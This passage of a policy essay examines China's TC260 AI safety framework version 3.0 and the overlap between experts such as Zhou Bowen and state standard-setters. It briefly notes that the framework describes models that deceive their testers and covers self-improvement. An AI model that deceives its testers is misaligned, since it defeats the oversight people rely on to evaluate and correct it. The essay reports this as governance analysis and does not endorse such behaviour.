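Version 3.0 is better evidence for Colville's view than the chatbots. TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority and classifies foreign export controls, which cut off the supply of chips, as a safety risk inherent to AI. OhmyNews reports that the list of risks also includes threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", and that an appendix makes respect for national sovereignty a principle of trustworthy AI. Many Western researchers would regard these as political matters, not safety risks. But the same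 document also gives an unusually specific account of models that deceive their testers. Colville's warning therefore applies much more to the general word *anquan* than to a passage that names a particular behaviour.

### Experts who help the state write its texts

In practice the experts and the state overlap, although both sceptical arguments treat them as separate. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who proposed yellow lines in 2024, now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Sheehan describes people inside the Chinese system working to bring these issues to officials' attention, and his main example is the working group.

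The overlap began before Zhou took the chair. The Shanghai AI Innovation Center, apparently the legal entity behind Zhou's laboratory, helped write a January 2026 TC260 draft guide to safe AI applications. So did Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance's Volcano Engine, as well as CNCERT and the regulator's data centre, which led versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework. Two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan contributed even to the content standards that Colville criticises.

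In these cases an idea could reach a company through a state document that an intermediary had helped to write, and a company engineer on the same committee might hear the idea before the document was published. Asking whether the state or the intermediary was responsible would then make little sense.

This reply would be impossible to disprove if every state text counted as expert influence because an expert took part. A fairer test is whether a text moved towards an expert's known position after that person joined the work. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, Zhou became chair of the working group and the framework gained its passages on deceptive models and self-improvement. However, Mythos and the July break-in happened in the same twelve months and could also explain the new passages, and the working group is not on record as an author of version 3.0.
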